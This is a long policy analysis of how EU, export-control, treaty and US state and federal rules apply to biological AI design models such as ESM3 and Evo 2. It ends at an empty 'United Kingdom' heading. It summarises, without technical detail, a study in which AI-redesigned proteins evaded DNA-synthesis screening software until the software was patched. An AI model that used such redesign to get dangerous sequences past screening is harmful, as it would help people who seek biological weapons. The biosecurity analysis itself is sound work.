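Two proposals from December 2025 are called the "Biotech Act", and news reports don't always distinguish them. One is a regulation, which contains the biosecurity chapter. The other is a directive on the marketing of genetically modified micro-organisms and the processing of organs, according to the European Economic and Social Committee, which advised on both. The directive has moved much faster than the regulation.

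In June 2026 the Council agreed its position on the directive only (Euronews, *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive*, 2026). Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European Biotech Directive* reports that ministers then held a first policy debate on the regulation, which is at a much earlier stage.

Parliament is in a similar position. It voted on the directive on micro-organisms and organs in late November, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Plenary round-up* (2026), which doesn't list the regulation among the session's main votes. *GM microbes* (2026), by Save Our Seeds, which campaigns against looser rules for modified organisms, gives 7 December as the date of the first negotiation with the Council on the directive.

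Parliament doesn't yet appear to have adopted a position on the regulation. Vytenis Andriukaitis is leading the work for the health committee and Wouter Beke for the industry committee, as the Spanish industry association AseBio reported in *Vytenis Andriukaitis and Wouter Beke will lead the debate*. They presented their amendments in June. Other members have since proposed many more, including 255 in one batch, the European Parliament's *Amendments 603–857*.

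Much of the debate has nothing to do with AI. AseBio (2026) describes many changes to the rules for clinical trials, including a new expert committee and a cut from 42 to 28 days for one stage of review. Members who care mostly about getting medicines to patients sooner may not spend much time on Article 52. That could make a small amendment on AI models easier to pass, or easier to give up in negotiations.

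The Commission published much of its supporting analysis only after making the proposal. Its *European Biotech Act* (2026), a staff document dated 26 May, is an addendum to both proposals. According to *Bridging the Gap* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, the staff document sets out the evidence for simpler regulation and more support for innovation, balanced by strict safeguards for safety, public health and data. The staff document's annexes show that the Commission's health department led the work and that the department that houses the AI Office sat on the coordinating group. Because the people who supervise general-purpose models had a chance to comment, the decision to monitor specialist models without regulating their developers was probably deliberate.

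Several organisations had asked the Commission to do more about biosecurity. *Priorities to uphold European biosecurity in 2025*, a briefing by the Centre for Future Generations, RAND Europe, IBBIS and others, argued that a push for faster biotechnology also needs more attention to biosecurity. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, also made biosecurity one of four themes in its own submission on the Biotech Act, alongside factories, infrastructure and regulatory sandboxes. In a June 2025 report, Members of the European Parliament called for responsible access to synthetic biology tools and for the EU to close gaps in biosecurity (European Parliament, *MEPs' blueprint to strengthen EU biotech and biomanufacturing sectors*).

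Some advocates had asked more specifically for a permanent expert group on biosecurity, EU-wide screening standards, and compulsory outside assessments of dangerous capabilities in both specialist and general-purpose models. The Commission's proposal includes a version of the expert group and the screening standards, but not the assessments.

A second Biotech Act may offer another chance to place duties on developers. In April the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) expected the Commission to propose one later in the year. But that act is meant to cover industrial biotechnology and manufacturing, so the regulation now in Parliament is better suited to these duties.

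### Whether screening makes duties on developers unnecessary

If suppliers could recognise every dangerous sequence and customer, there would be much less reason to impose duties on developers. The best test of whether suppliers can recognise dangerous sequences is a study by Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, many of them at Microsoft, published in *Science* in October 2025.

Researchers used openly available AI design tools to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern. They aimed to change each protein's sequence while keeping its structure, and so perhaps its function. They then ran the sequences through four screening programs of the kind that DNA companies use. The programs recognised the natural proteins well but were unreliable on the redesigned ones, because they look for similarity to known sequences, which the redesign had reduced.

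The researchers alerted the software's makers and worked with them on fixes before publishing. The repaired programs caught on average about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to still work.

Both sides of the argument can use this result. AI tools had opened a gap in screening that suppliers didn't know about, but a software update could mostly close it without restricting any models. Someone who thinks regulators should concentrate on materials could reasonably call this a success.

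The 97% figure covers only the versions that computer predictions rated most likely to work. The researchers didn't make the proteins, so the share of working ones that would escape screening is unknown. It could be lower than 3%, since many redesigned proteins probably do nothing. The study also tested only the software. A supplier that checks its customers as well might stop an order that the software passes, and one that hasn't installed the update will catch fewer of the redesigned proteins.

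All the redesigned proteins were also versions of something already known to be dangerous. A harmful protein with no close relative on any screening list would be harder to detect. ESM3's fluorescent protein shows that models can already design proteins quite different from natural ones, at least for a harmless and very well-studied kind. To catch harmful designs that do not closely resemble anything on the lists, suppliers would need software that predicts what a sequence does instead of checking what it resembles. Biological AI models are the obvious basis for such software, which is a good reason not to restrict them carelessly.

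Gaps in coverage are probably a bigger problem than the screening software. The Biotech Act wouldn't bind a supplier outside the EU that serves customers outside the EU. States can make their own DNA. Some hazards don't involve DNA orders at all, such as the toxic chemicals that the redirected drug-discovery model generated.

Some customers who pose a risk can pass every check. State-backed researchers of the kind that worried Anthropic may have the real institutions, publications and suitable facilities that suppliers look for under Article 44. Honest scientists who might have an accident may have them too. If a well-run laboratory orders a new design that matches nothing on the list, the supplier has no reason to stop the order, and nobody has warned the laboratory that the design might be hazardous.

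How much screening helps therefore depends on the case:

- For the open ESM3 (case B), it is one of the few controls left after release, and better screening is worth far more than another promise from the developer.
- For the immune-escape predictor (case C), it should work fairly well against outsiders. The variants are close to a known virus, so software should recognise them. It does much less about insiders, because people who work on that virus usually have a legitimate need.
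- For the agent (case D), the supplier sees only the final order. It can't tell whether a person or an agent designed the sequence, and for most purposes it doesn't need to.
- For the large ESM3 (case A) and a general-purpose model with extra biological training (case E), the worry is designs that look unfamiliar, which is where screening is weakest.

Treating the two kinds of control as substitutes is also a problem, because a good design model may weaken screening. If regulators rely entirely on suppliers and ignore what new models can do, the suppliers' screening software may become less effective without anyone noticing. No law required Wittmann and colleagues to look for the weakness they found, and none would require the developer of the next design tool to look for one.

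Screening weakens the case for restricting access to biological models, particularly those whose dangerous output would closely resemble something already on a list. It weakens the case for evaluating them much less. Before release, the developer of a powerful design model could run its output through current screening software and privately tell the software's makers what got through. This would take some time and computing power, but the developer could still publish the weights, and suppliers would have a chance to update their software before anyone could download the model.

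## Export control and the Biological Weapons Convention

Export control already applies to software and know-how as well as goods. The European Union's *Dual-use Regulation 2021/821* (2021) defines dual-use items broadly enough to include anything that people can use to design biological weapons, so a biological AI model could well be one. But exporters normally need a licence only for items on the EU's control list, and no entry on it seems to cover such a model today.

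Behind these rules is the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons themselves. It binds governments, which must then make laws for everyone else.

### What counts as an export

The EU's common list is Annex I of the regulation. Exporting anything on it from the EU always requires a licence, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the export software company AEB. National authorities grant the licences, which may cover a single shipment or many exports to trusted countries.

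Under Article 2 of the regulation, emailing listed software to someone outside the EU is an export, and so is making it available to them electronically. If biological models were listed, a laboratory in Lyon that put one on a server for colleagues in Brazil would be exporting it.

A hosted model (case A) is harder to classify. A customer abroad receives only the output, so the developer could argue that the software never left the EU. An authority might reply that the customer can use the software electronically, which is close to what the regulation describes.

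### Whether weights are software or technology

The list treats software and technology separately, and model weights do not fit clearly into either category. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), the November 2025 version of the list, defines software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute. Weights alone are numbers that do nothing until a program loads them. But developers usually release the weights and the program together, and that package is probably software.

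Technology means specific information needed to develop, produce or use goods. It includes technical data, and the list's examples of such data include models, formulae, algorithms and tables. The drafters presumably meant engineering models, but an AI model's weights could arguably count as technical data.

Whether model weights count as software or technology matters because only technology has an exemption for basic scientific research. Both are exempt if they are in the public domain. A university that wanted to rely on the research exemption would have to argue that its weights were technology.

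Qureshi and colleagues are right that the list names no biological AI model weights or software, but entry 2D352 comes fairly close. It covers software that can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data and is specially designed for certain automated machines that make DNA. Evo 2 can write a sequence, but it doesn't build anything, and its developers didn't design it for those machines. The agent in case D might qualify if its developer had built it to turn a design into finished DNA on a listed machine.

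Export controls might also cover a model through the technology entries. Entry 1E001 covers technology for developing or producing listed materials, which include pathogens, toxins and genetic elements, but only "required" technology, meaning the part that is peculiarly responsible for the controlled characteristics. The large ESM3 is useful for thousands of proteins, so it is hard to fit within this definition. A narrow predictor for a listed virus (case C) fits better, although its developer could argue that predicting a trait doesn't tell anyone how to make the virus.

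Export controls may apply more easily to a model's output than to the model itself. If a European host's model gave a user on another continent a new, unpublished design for a listed toxin, the design might count as technology for producing a listed material. The host could be exporting without a licence, perhaps without realising it. Nobody seems to have tested this reading in court, but it gives hosts a legal reason to filter outputs.

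### What the lists and discussions of 2025 and 2026 cover

The EU takes most of the biological entries on its export control list from the Australia Group, in which 42 countries and the EU coordinate export controls on items relevant to chemical and biological weapons. The Group's lists aren't legally binding, and each member decides which licences to grant.

The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software*, dated 1 October 2025, controls software only where an entry specifically mentions it, and only the entry for DNA synthesis machines does. That entry covers machines that make continuous DNA or RNA longer than 500 bases. The EU list published in November set the threshold at 1,500 bases and added a condition about error rates, so its controls on both the machines and their software were narrower.

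The Australia Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (27 March 2026) covers the pathogens it names whether they are natural, modified or synthesised from scratch. It would therefore cover a listed virus made from an AI-written genome. A wholly new pathogen might not match any name on the list, and the list would not cover the model that designed it.

The software entry shows that the Group can act on design tools. Before the Group adopted the control in 2021, the US Bureau of Industry and Security had identified this software as an emerging technology to evaluate. The Bureau accepted that the software had substantial civilian benefits but judged that people could misuse it for biological weapons. Much the same argument applies to some biological AI models.

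So far the Australia Group has done no more than discuss AI. At its July 2025 meeting in Sydney, members discussed emerging technology, including AI, and "noted both its benefits and risks", according to the chair's statement (Australia Group, 2025). The statement from the June 2026 meeting in Paris has almost the same sentence (Australia Group, 2026). Members updated the control lists at both meetings, but neither statement announces a control on AI models.

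The EU replaced its own export control list on 20 November 2026. The additions that AEB describes include chip-making equipment, electronic components, special materials and aerospace technology, but no biological AI models.

### Open release and misuse at home

For export purposes, software is in the public domain if it has been made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright restrictions don't change this. A developer who publishes weights for anyone to copy can therefore usually rely on the public-domain exemption, even if the model would otherwise be subject to export control.

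This would exempt much of what biosecurity specialists worry about. Some dangerous tools were fully open, and Chan and colleagues report that 82.5% of the 57 advanced tools in the Global Risk Index had at least one open-source component.

The public-domain exemption also rewards less careful release. If a model were on an export control list, a developer could avoid the licence requirement by uploading the weights without conditions, but would need licences if it checked users and forbade them to share the weights, because those restrictions keep the model out of the public domain.

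However, the exemption may not cover information that is being published for the first time. In 2012 the Dutch government required Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center to get an export licence before sending a paper on bird flu transmission to an American journal. The team obtained the licence but challenged the requirement. A district court sided with the government in 2013, finding that the exemption covers only information that is already public and that the research had too practical an aim to count as basic research. An appeal court set the judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, which left the question open.

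If a court applied the same reasoning to a listed model, its developer would need a licence for the first upload, but nobody would need one for later copies. Listing would then be much more useful, because the authority could consider the licence before anyone could download the model rather than after.

The basic research exemption covers only work done principally to learn about fundamental principles, without a specific practical aim. A purely theoretical study of protein evolution might qualify, but a model for choosing vaccines probably would not. *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (European Commission, 2021) gives research organisations non-binding guidance on internal checks for dual-use work. It leaves researchers responsible for complying with the regulation.

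Even a perfect export rule would not address misuse within the EU. FSFE's *EU Export Control Regime and Free Software* explains that, under the earlier regulation, dual-use items could move freely within the EU, apart from some particularly sensitive ones. The present regulation works in much the same way. A developer in Paris could therefore give a listed model to a dangerous user in the same city without exporting anything.

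### The catch-all for biological weapons

Article 4 of the regulation covers items that are not on the list. It works in three ways:

- If the authority tells an exporter that an item is or may be intended for use in connection with biological weapons, the exporter needs a licence.
- If the exporter already knows that the item is intended for such a use, it must tell the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.
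- A member state may also require a licence when the exporter merely has grounds for suspicion.

The EU's *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* already contained the first rule, and the UK kept a version of it after leaving the EU.

This is probably the strongest export-control power over biological AI models today, because it applies whether or not a model is general-purpose or listed in Annex I. If an authority learned that a foreign weapons programme was trying to obtain the weights of a privately held European model, it could intervene before the developer sent them. If the programme sought API access instead, the authority would have to treat that access as an export before it could intervene.

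The public-domain exemption is part of the notes to the list, so on its wording it does not limit the catch-all in Article 4. But the catch-all works best when the recipient can be identified. The developer of an open model doesn't know who will download it, and an authority can rarely say in advance that any of those people intends to use it for a weapon. The catch-all also depends on intelligence about users, so it does not give developers a general duty to test what their models can do.

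The regulation also covers brokers, who arrange deals between other parties, when they supply services from the EU for listed items intended for biological weapons (Sidley, *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update*, 2021). Because this rule applies only to listed items, it doesn't currently cover biological AI models.

### The proposal to list biological models

Qureshi and colleagues suggest adding biological foundation models to the EU list. They argue that this would address the spread of models across borders, which the AI Act was not designed to stop because it focuses on the EU market. They accept that misuse inside the EU would need other measures.

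Listing has some advantages. Export authorities already handle licences, investigate suspicious buyers and consider foreign weapons programmes, which may be among the users most able to exploit a biological model. A licence condition could also bar a foreign customer from passing on the weights.

The first difficulty is deciding what to list. Existing entries mostly rely on properties an inspector can measure, such as a fermenter's capacity in litres. There is no agreed measure of a model's ability to help with misuse.

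One option is a new entry that reuses wording already in the list. A technical note defines "endow or enhance pathogenicity", with examples that include virulence, transmissibility and evading immunity. The new entry could cover software specially designed to predict or design such changes in a listed agent. This would cover many models like case C but not ESM3, which would limit the burden on ordinary protein research. It would also miss a broad model that was good at the same task.

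An EU licence rule would also have limited geographic reach. American developers made ESM3 and Evo 2, so the rule would cover those models only when someone exported them from the EU. China, which has its own large protein models, is not a member of the Australia Group. European laboratories could face more paperwork than their competitors, while a determined buyer could still get an equivalent model elsewhere.

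Finally, whether an export licence is granted depends mainly on the recipient. The licensing authority might ask for evidence of what the model can do, but a developer who never exported the model would not have to provide any. Export-control listing might work reasonably well for closely held, high-risk models, but it would not replace a duty to assess models before release.

The EU may be able to control an item without the agreement of every Australia Group member. Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list* explains that a January 2024 Commission white paper proposed using the Commission's delegated powers to list items that a few members of an international regime had blocked. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025) reports that the 2025 update included controls that lacked unanimous agreement in those regimes but that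 EU member states had endorsed.

A single member state could act first by adding biological models to its national control list. This might be the quickest way to try out a narrow definition. Other member states could then require licences for the same items, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains. The Commission published the latest compilation of these lists in July.

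### What the Convention and Resolution 1540 ask of states

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, according to SIPRI (2019), a peace research institute in Stockholm. Three of its articles matter most here:

- **Article I** bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological agents and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It also bans weapons and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes.
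- **Article III** bans states from transferring these things to anyone, and from helping any state, group of states or international organisation to make or acquire them.
- **Article IV** requires each state to take any necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" the activities banned by Article I on its territory and anywhere else under its control.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention applies to biological agents and toxins regardless of their origin or method of production, so it covers biological weapons designed with AI. A biological AI model is neither an agent nor a toxin, and a protein model built for medicine isn't equipment designed for hostile use. Training or owning such a model therefore doesn't breach the Convention, but a state would breach it by using the model to develop a biological weapon.

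Article IV provides the better argument for new duties on developers. If a government has good evidence that a certain kind of model would substantially help someone make a weapon, the article's duty to "prevent" might require it to do more than punish people afterwards. But the article leaves the choice of measures to each state, so a government could reasonably claim that controlling pathogens and DNA is enough. The Convention has no inspectorate to contradict that claim.

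Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, deals more directly with terrorists and other private actors. It binds all UN members, including those outside the Convention. States must prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring or using biological weapons, and from helping or financing such attempts. A recital in the EU's export regulation, reproduced by Lexaris, cites the resolution and describes its requirement for domestic controls against proliferation.

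Those controls must cover "related materials", which the resolution defines as materials, equipment and technology that treaties, multilateral arrangements or national lists already cover. Using the resolution to argue for regulating models is therefore rather circular, because governments have to control listed technology, but the resolution doesn't clearly require them to list biological models.

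The Convention and the resolution bind states and don't bind developers directly. A company can breach only the national laws that implement them, and a regulator can't fine it for failing to meet a state's obligations.

### Talks on strengthening the Convention

In 2022 the Convention's members set up a working group to strengthen it. In its June 2026 statement, the Australia Group urged progress on compliance and verification, and on two planned mechanisms, one for international cooperation and one for reviewing science and technology. The head of the Convention's support unit briefed the Group on both mechanisms. The statement mentions AI only in its account of the Group's own technical discussions. The Convention talks do not appear to have produced any agreed duties for AI developers.

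In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention using an AI verification system. Such a system might help detect weapons programmes, but detecting them is a different task from assessing biological models.

Experts from many countries could use the Convention's science and technology mechanism to agree on which model abilities deserve concern. This would give the Australia Group a better basis for adding an entry to its control list. But the Convention's members decide by consensus, so a few governments could delay even that agreement.

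### What a developer would have to know

National laws implementing the Convention mainly ban weapons and deliberate help with making them. Some of the offences closest to a developer's conduct are these:

| Law | What it forbids | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| UK, Biological Weapons Act 1974 | Transferring an agent or toxin that someone is likely to use for non-peaceful purposes | Knowing this or having reason to believe it |
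| US, section 175 of the federal criminal code | Helping a foreign state or any organisation to develop, produce or acquire an agent or toxin for use as a weapon | Knowledge |
| Germany, War Weapons Control Act | Promoting someone else's development or production of biological weapons | Intent, or gross carelessness for a lower penalty |

The British offence concerns the agent or toxin itself, so it wouldn't normally cover supplying model weights. A prosecutor would probably have to rely on the ordinary law against assisting crimes. The American and German offences are broader because they also cover helping, which could include supplying software.

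A developer who adapted a model for a customer it knew to be making a weapon would clearly risk prosecution. A host that learned a customer was making a weapon and kept the account open might risk it too. But a developer who published a protein model for medical research would probably commit no offence under the American law, even if a stranger later misused it, because knowing that someone might misuse a model is different from knowing that one is helping a weapons project.

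Germany's rule on gross carelessness could in principle apply more widely. If a developer ignored clear warnings that a model was unusually good at enhancing a dangerous virus and published it without any checks, a prosecutor could argue that this was grossly careless. The prosecutor would still have to connect the model to somebody's work on a weapon.

Laws whose duties depend on what a developer knows can also discourage developers from looking for problems. A company that monitors its users may discover something that obliges it to act, and could more easily say it didn't know if it collected no information. Some courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but failing to run a biosecurity evaluation is unlikely to meet that standard if no law requires one.

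## Rules in the United States, the United Kingdom and China

The Biological Weapons Convention leaves each government to decide how to prevent biological weapons on its own territory. The United States, the United Kingdom and China mostly control pathogens, synthetic DNA and laboratory research. None of them clearly requires the developer of a biological AI model to find out how dangerous it is before release. China probably comes closest, because its rules on biotechnology and research ethics are broad enough to cover some of these models.

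In April 2026, Manlangit and colleagues examined 14 American and 4 British instruments, from statutes to agency guidance, and found no enforceable duty that would apply to a protein-design model's output before someone made physical material. Their work is only a first pass, because they did it in a weekend without independent legal review. The United States has since issued a new policy on synthetic DNA, but that policy also applies only once someone wants to make physical material.

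### California and New York

Two American states have laws on the most advanced AI models, and both laws mention biological weapons. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, sets three tests:

- A "foundation model" has a broad training data set, aims for general output and can adapt to a wide range of distinctive tasks.
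- A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations.
- The developer of a frontier model is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

The large ESM3 (case A) might pass the first test. California's definition doesn't mention language, unlike the European Commission's guidelines, although a developer could argue that a data set made up of proteins isn't broad. The argument would be academic, because ESM3's training took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a ninety-third of the threshold. Evo 2 is at about a fiftieth. By the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × P × D, a protein model with as many parameters as the large ESM3 would reach the threshold only with

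D = 10²⁶ / (6 × 98.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁴ training tokens,

or about 220 passes through the whole ESM3 dataset. Nobody has an obvious reason to train a protein model like that.

Developers above the threshold have duties that cover biology. A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments before or when it deploys a new model. A risk is "catastrophic" if the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The listed ways this could happen include giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

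California's law lets developers choose their own tests and decide what counts as passing. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework, but an undemanding framework would be easy to follow. Smaller frontier developers must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the penalty clause mentions only large developers. A developer whose model weights are stolen must report the theft only if it leads to death or injury or meets another of the law's definitions of an incident.

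SB 53 mainly responds to worries about chatbots. A California State Senate press release quotes the state's expert working group, which found growing evidence that foundation models contribute to weapons risks "for novices". Sandbrink distinguishes this kind of risk, lowering the barrier to misuse, from increasing the worst possible harm, which is mainly what biological AI models would do.

The final amendments narrowed the bill. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, they excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. Covering biological models would therefore now take another act.

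California's lawmakers acknowledged in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but it must keep them focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" and on well-resourced developers. As general-purpose models grow, this focus will probably push the compute threshold even further above the compute used to train biological models.

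California's law treats an altered model (case E) slightly differently than the EU does. It counts the compute for later training along with the original run, so a frontier developer that adds biological training to its own model stays covered. Anyone else who adds such training becomes a frontier developer only if they use more than 10²⁶ operations themselves. The EU's indicator is a third of the original model's compute. A university group that adapts an open model to virus data will use far less compute than either threshold.

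In case D, the language model's developer may well have a duty under SB 53. The law excludes harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software only if the frontier model "did not materially contribute". A language model that chooses a biological tool, runs it and interprets the result has arguably contributed materially. Its developer should therefore consider such combinations, although SB 53 does not require the biological model's developer to help.

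Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the amendments bring the act into line with California's and give the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules.

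The New York State Senate's amending bill, *S. 8828*, uses the same definitions and 10²⁶ threshold as California, so it does not cover ESM3 or Evo 2 either. New York is stricter on some points. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement and share the cost of supervision.

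The New York act exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. Few universities could afford a 10²⁶-operation training run, but the exemption would matter if lawmakers lowered the threshold for biological models. Steph Guerra, lead author on RAND's August report, told Axios that open tools and data, including those from academia and research institutes, are more concerning than drug companies' proprietary ones, because access to the proprietary ones is already restricted. A law that combines a revenue test with a university exemption would apply mainly to large companies and leave out many developers of the open tools she finds more concerning.

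Federal policy may stop states from going further. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration would need a court or Congress to override one. Losing California's SB 53 would make little difference to biological models because it doesn't cover them. A broad federal ban on state AI laws would matter more because it could prevent California from passing the extra legislation it expects to need.

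### Federal plans and the White House Accord

The United States has had no federal reporting rule for biological AI models since the Trump administration revoked the 2023 executive order. The biosecurity section of the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan concentrates on synthetic DNA. It recommends that institutions with federal research funding use only suppliers that screen orders and customers, and that suppliers share information about suspicious customers. The plan also calls for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, to evaluate frontier AI for national security risks. It imposes no duty on developers of protein or DNA models.

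Even a developer that wanted to test its model would have had little official help. In April 2025, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) pointed out that no government guidance identified the most important biological risks to evaluate. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had asked for public comments on the safety of chemical and biological models in 2024, but the request created no obligations, as Manlangit and colleagues note.

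The administration's main move on AI safety in 2026 was voluntary. On 29 September Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in training and use, including biosecurity and chemical risks.
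2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the rest.

The accord's terms go beyond what any American law requires of a biological AI developer, and California dropped outside audits from SB 53. But the accord creates no regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

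According to Mascellino, the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. The accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become law.

The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Two of them have worked on biological models, as Google makes AlphaFold and Nvidia helped to develop Evo 2. Most developers of biological models, including Biohub and nearly all university laboratories, didn't sign. It is also unclear whether the term "frontier" in the accord covers a signatory's specialist models, so Google could reasonably apply the four layers to Gemini but not to AlphaFold.

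A promise by companies also has no effect on copies of their models that they no longer hold. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) makes the same point about open models and recommends adaptive screening where a digital design could become physical material, such as at DNA suppliers and cloud laboratories.

### Conditions on research money

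The US government has much more power over researchers it funds. It attaches conditions to its grants, and an institution that breaks them can lose the grant. The government can therefore impose duties on a university laboratory without a new law from Congress.

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research. It mainly targets dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that could make an infectious agent or toxin more harmful, for example by making a virus spread more easily. The order stopped federal funding for such work in countries of concern, including China and Iran, and paused funding elsewhere until a new policy was ready. It also required agencies to replace the 2024 policy on risky biological research and the 2024 framework for synthesis screening.

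The National Institutes of Health responded in 2025 by telling its grantees to identify projects that might meet the definition, so that it could suspend or end them. The replacement research policy was due within 120 days, but in April 2026 Manlangit and colleagues still classed this area as "relevant but unsettled".

These rules don't clearly cover work done entirely on a computer. The 2024 policy's binding requirements applied to experiments with particular agents and toxins, and its guidance on computational work was voluntary. Manlangit and colleagues conclude that the 2025 order also creates no AI-specific trigger for the output of protein-design models. The more natural reading is that designing a more transmissible variant with a model doesn't enhance an agent until somebody makes the variant, though one could argue that the design work is itself research on an infectious agent.

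For the narrow immune-escape predictor in case C, whether federal review is required probably depends on how the laboratory gets its training data. If the laboratory makes and tests altered viruses to produce the data, federal reviewers may have to approve that part of the project. If it uses measurements that another group has already published, probably nobody has to review the work, even though the resulting model could be equally capable.

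The replacement for the screening framework arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out how the policy, known as NSTM-6, will work. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding, directly or through another grantee, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier has to:

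- screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that NIST has verified;
- verify its customers and report orders that raise concern;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The US policy's 50-nucleotide threshold should cover orders for almost any designed protein, because 50 nucleotides code for only about 16 amino acids. A fluorescent protein like the one from ESM3 needs roughly 700 nucleotides. Benchtop synthesis machines will have to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and test screening systems by trying to evade them. Suppliers previously had little outside pressure to run such tests. The EU's proposed Biotech Act has no comparable performance test for screening software.

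Violating the policy can lead to an immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility for more, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, which lets courts award three times the government's losses.

NSTM-6 takes full effect in October 2027, but it has gaps. Companies that use only private money can buy DNA from any supplier, and suppliers with no federally funded customers have little reason to pay for screening. A later administration could rewrite the policy, and NIST can do its part only if it has the budget.

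NSTM-6 controls what biological AI developers buy to test a design. A grantee that buys harmless DNA from a certified supplier would comply even if it also published the weights of a hazardous model.

A funding agency could still require anyone who uses federal money to train a model on sensitive virus data to evaluate it before release, with the same penalties for ignoring the condition. This would be a practical way to enforce something like Rivera's proposal for mandatory review of computer-based pathogen research, and it would cover many of the academic developers that the state laws don't. But it wouldn't cover EvolutionaryScale's work on ESM3 if private investors paid for all of it, and a laboratory with another source of money could decline the grant.

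### Bills before Congress

Congress has two bipartisan bills on synthesis screening, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants their sponsors to merge them into one law that covers every supplier, whoever the customer is. Under its plan, the Department of Commerce would issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years, and NIST would test screening software against both natural and AI-designed sequences.

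Screening seems to have better political prospects than most AI regulation. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes this to a rare combination of bipartisan security concerns, industry support for compulsory rules and recent biosecurity incidents. Hopkins also expects American rules to have effects abroad, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell in the United States. Congressional gridlock is still a risk. If the two bills do not pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, they will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

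Neither bill would cover model developers, because the screening rules apply to people who sell DNA. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit advanced AI systems to a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment. But it defines "advanced" using the same threshold as SB 53, 10²⁶ operations, so it would also exclude the large ESM3.

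Other proposals would protect biology companies rather than regulate them. *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA* (Starks, 2026) reports on a bipartisan bill from September that would direct the federal cybersecurity agency to strengthen protection for biotechnology, biomanufacturing and sensitive genomic data. That might make it harder to steal a privately held model or its training data. The agency would do most of the work, and the weights of open models are already public.

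The Harvard Belfer Center report by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues has an appendix of about 15 pages on legislative proposals concerning biosecurity and AI, which gives some idea of how many there are. The report also treats biological AI tools separately from general-purpose models, which the 10²⁶ bills don't do. Another appendix covers the Defense Production Act, the statute used in the 2023 executive order to require reports from developers. The act is still in force in some form, so a president could probably try to use it again to require reports on biological models. A reporting requirement would still be much weaker than a duty to test, and the next president could cancel it just as quickly.

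### The United Kingdom

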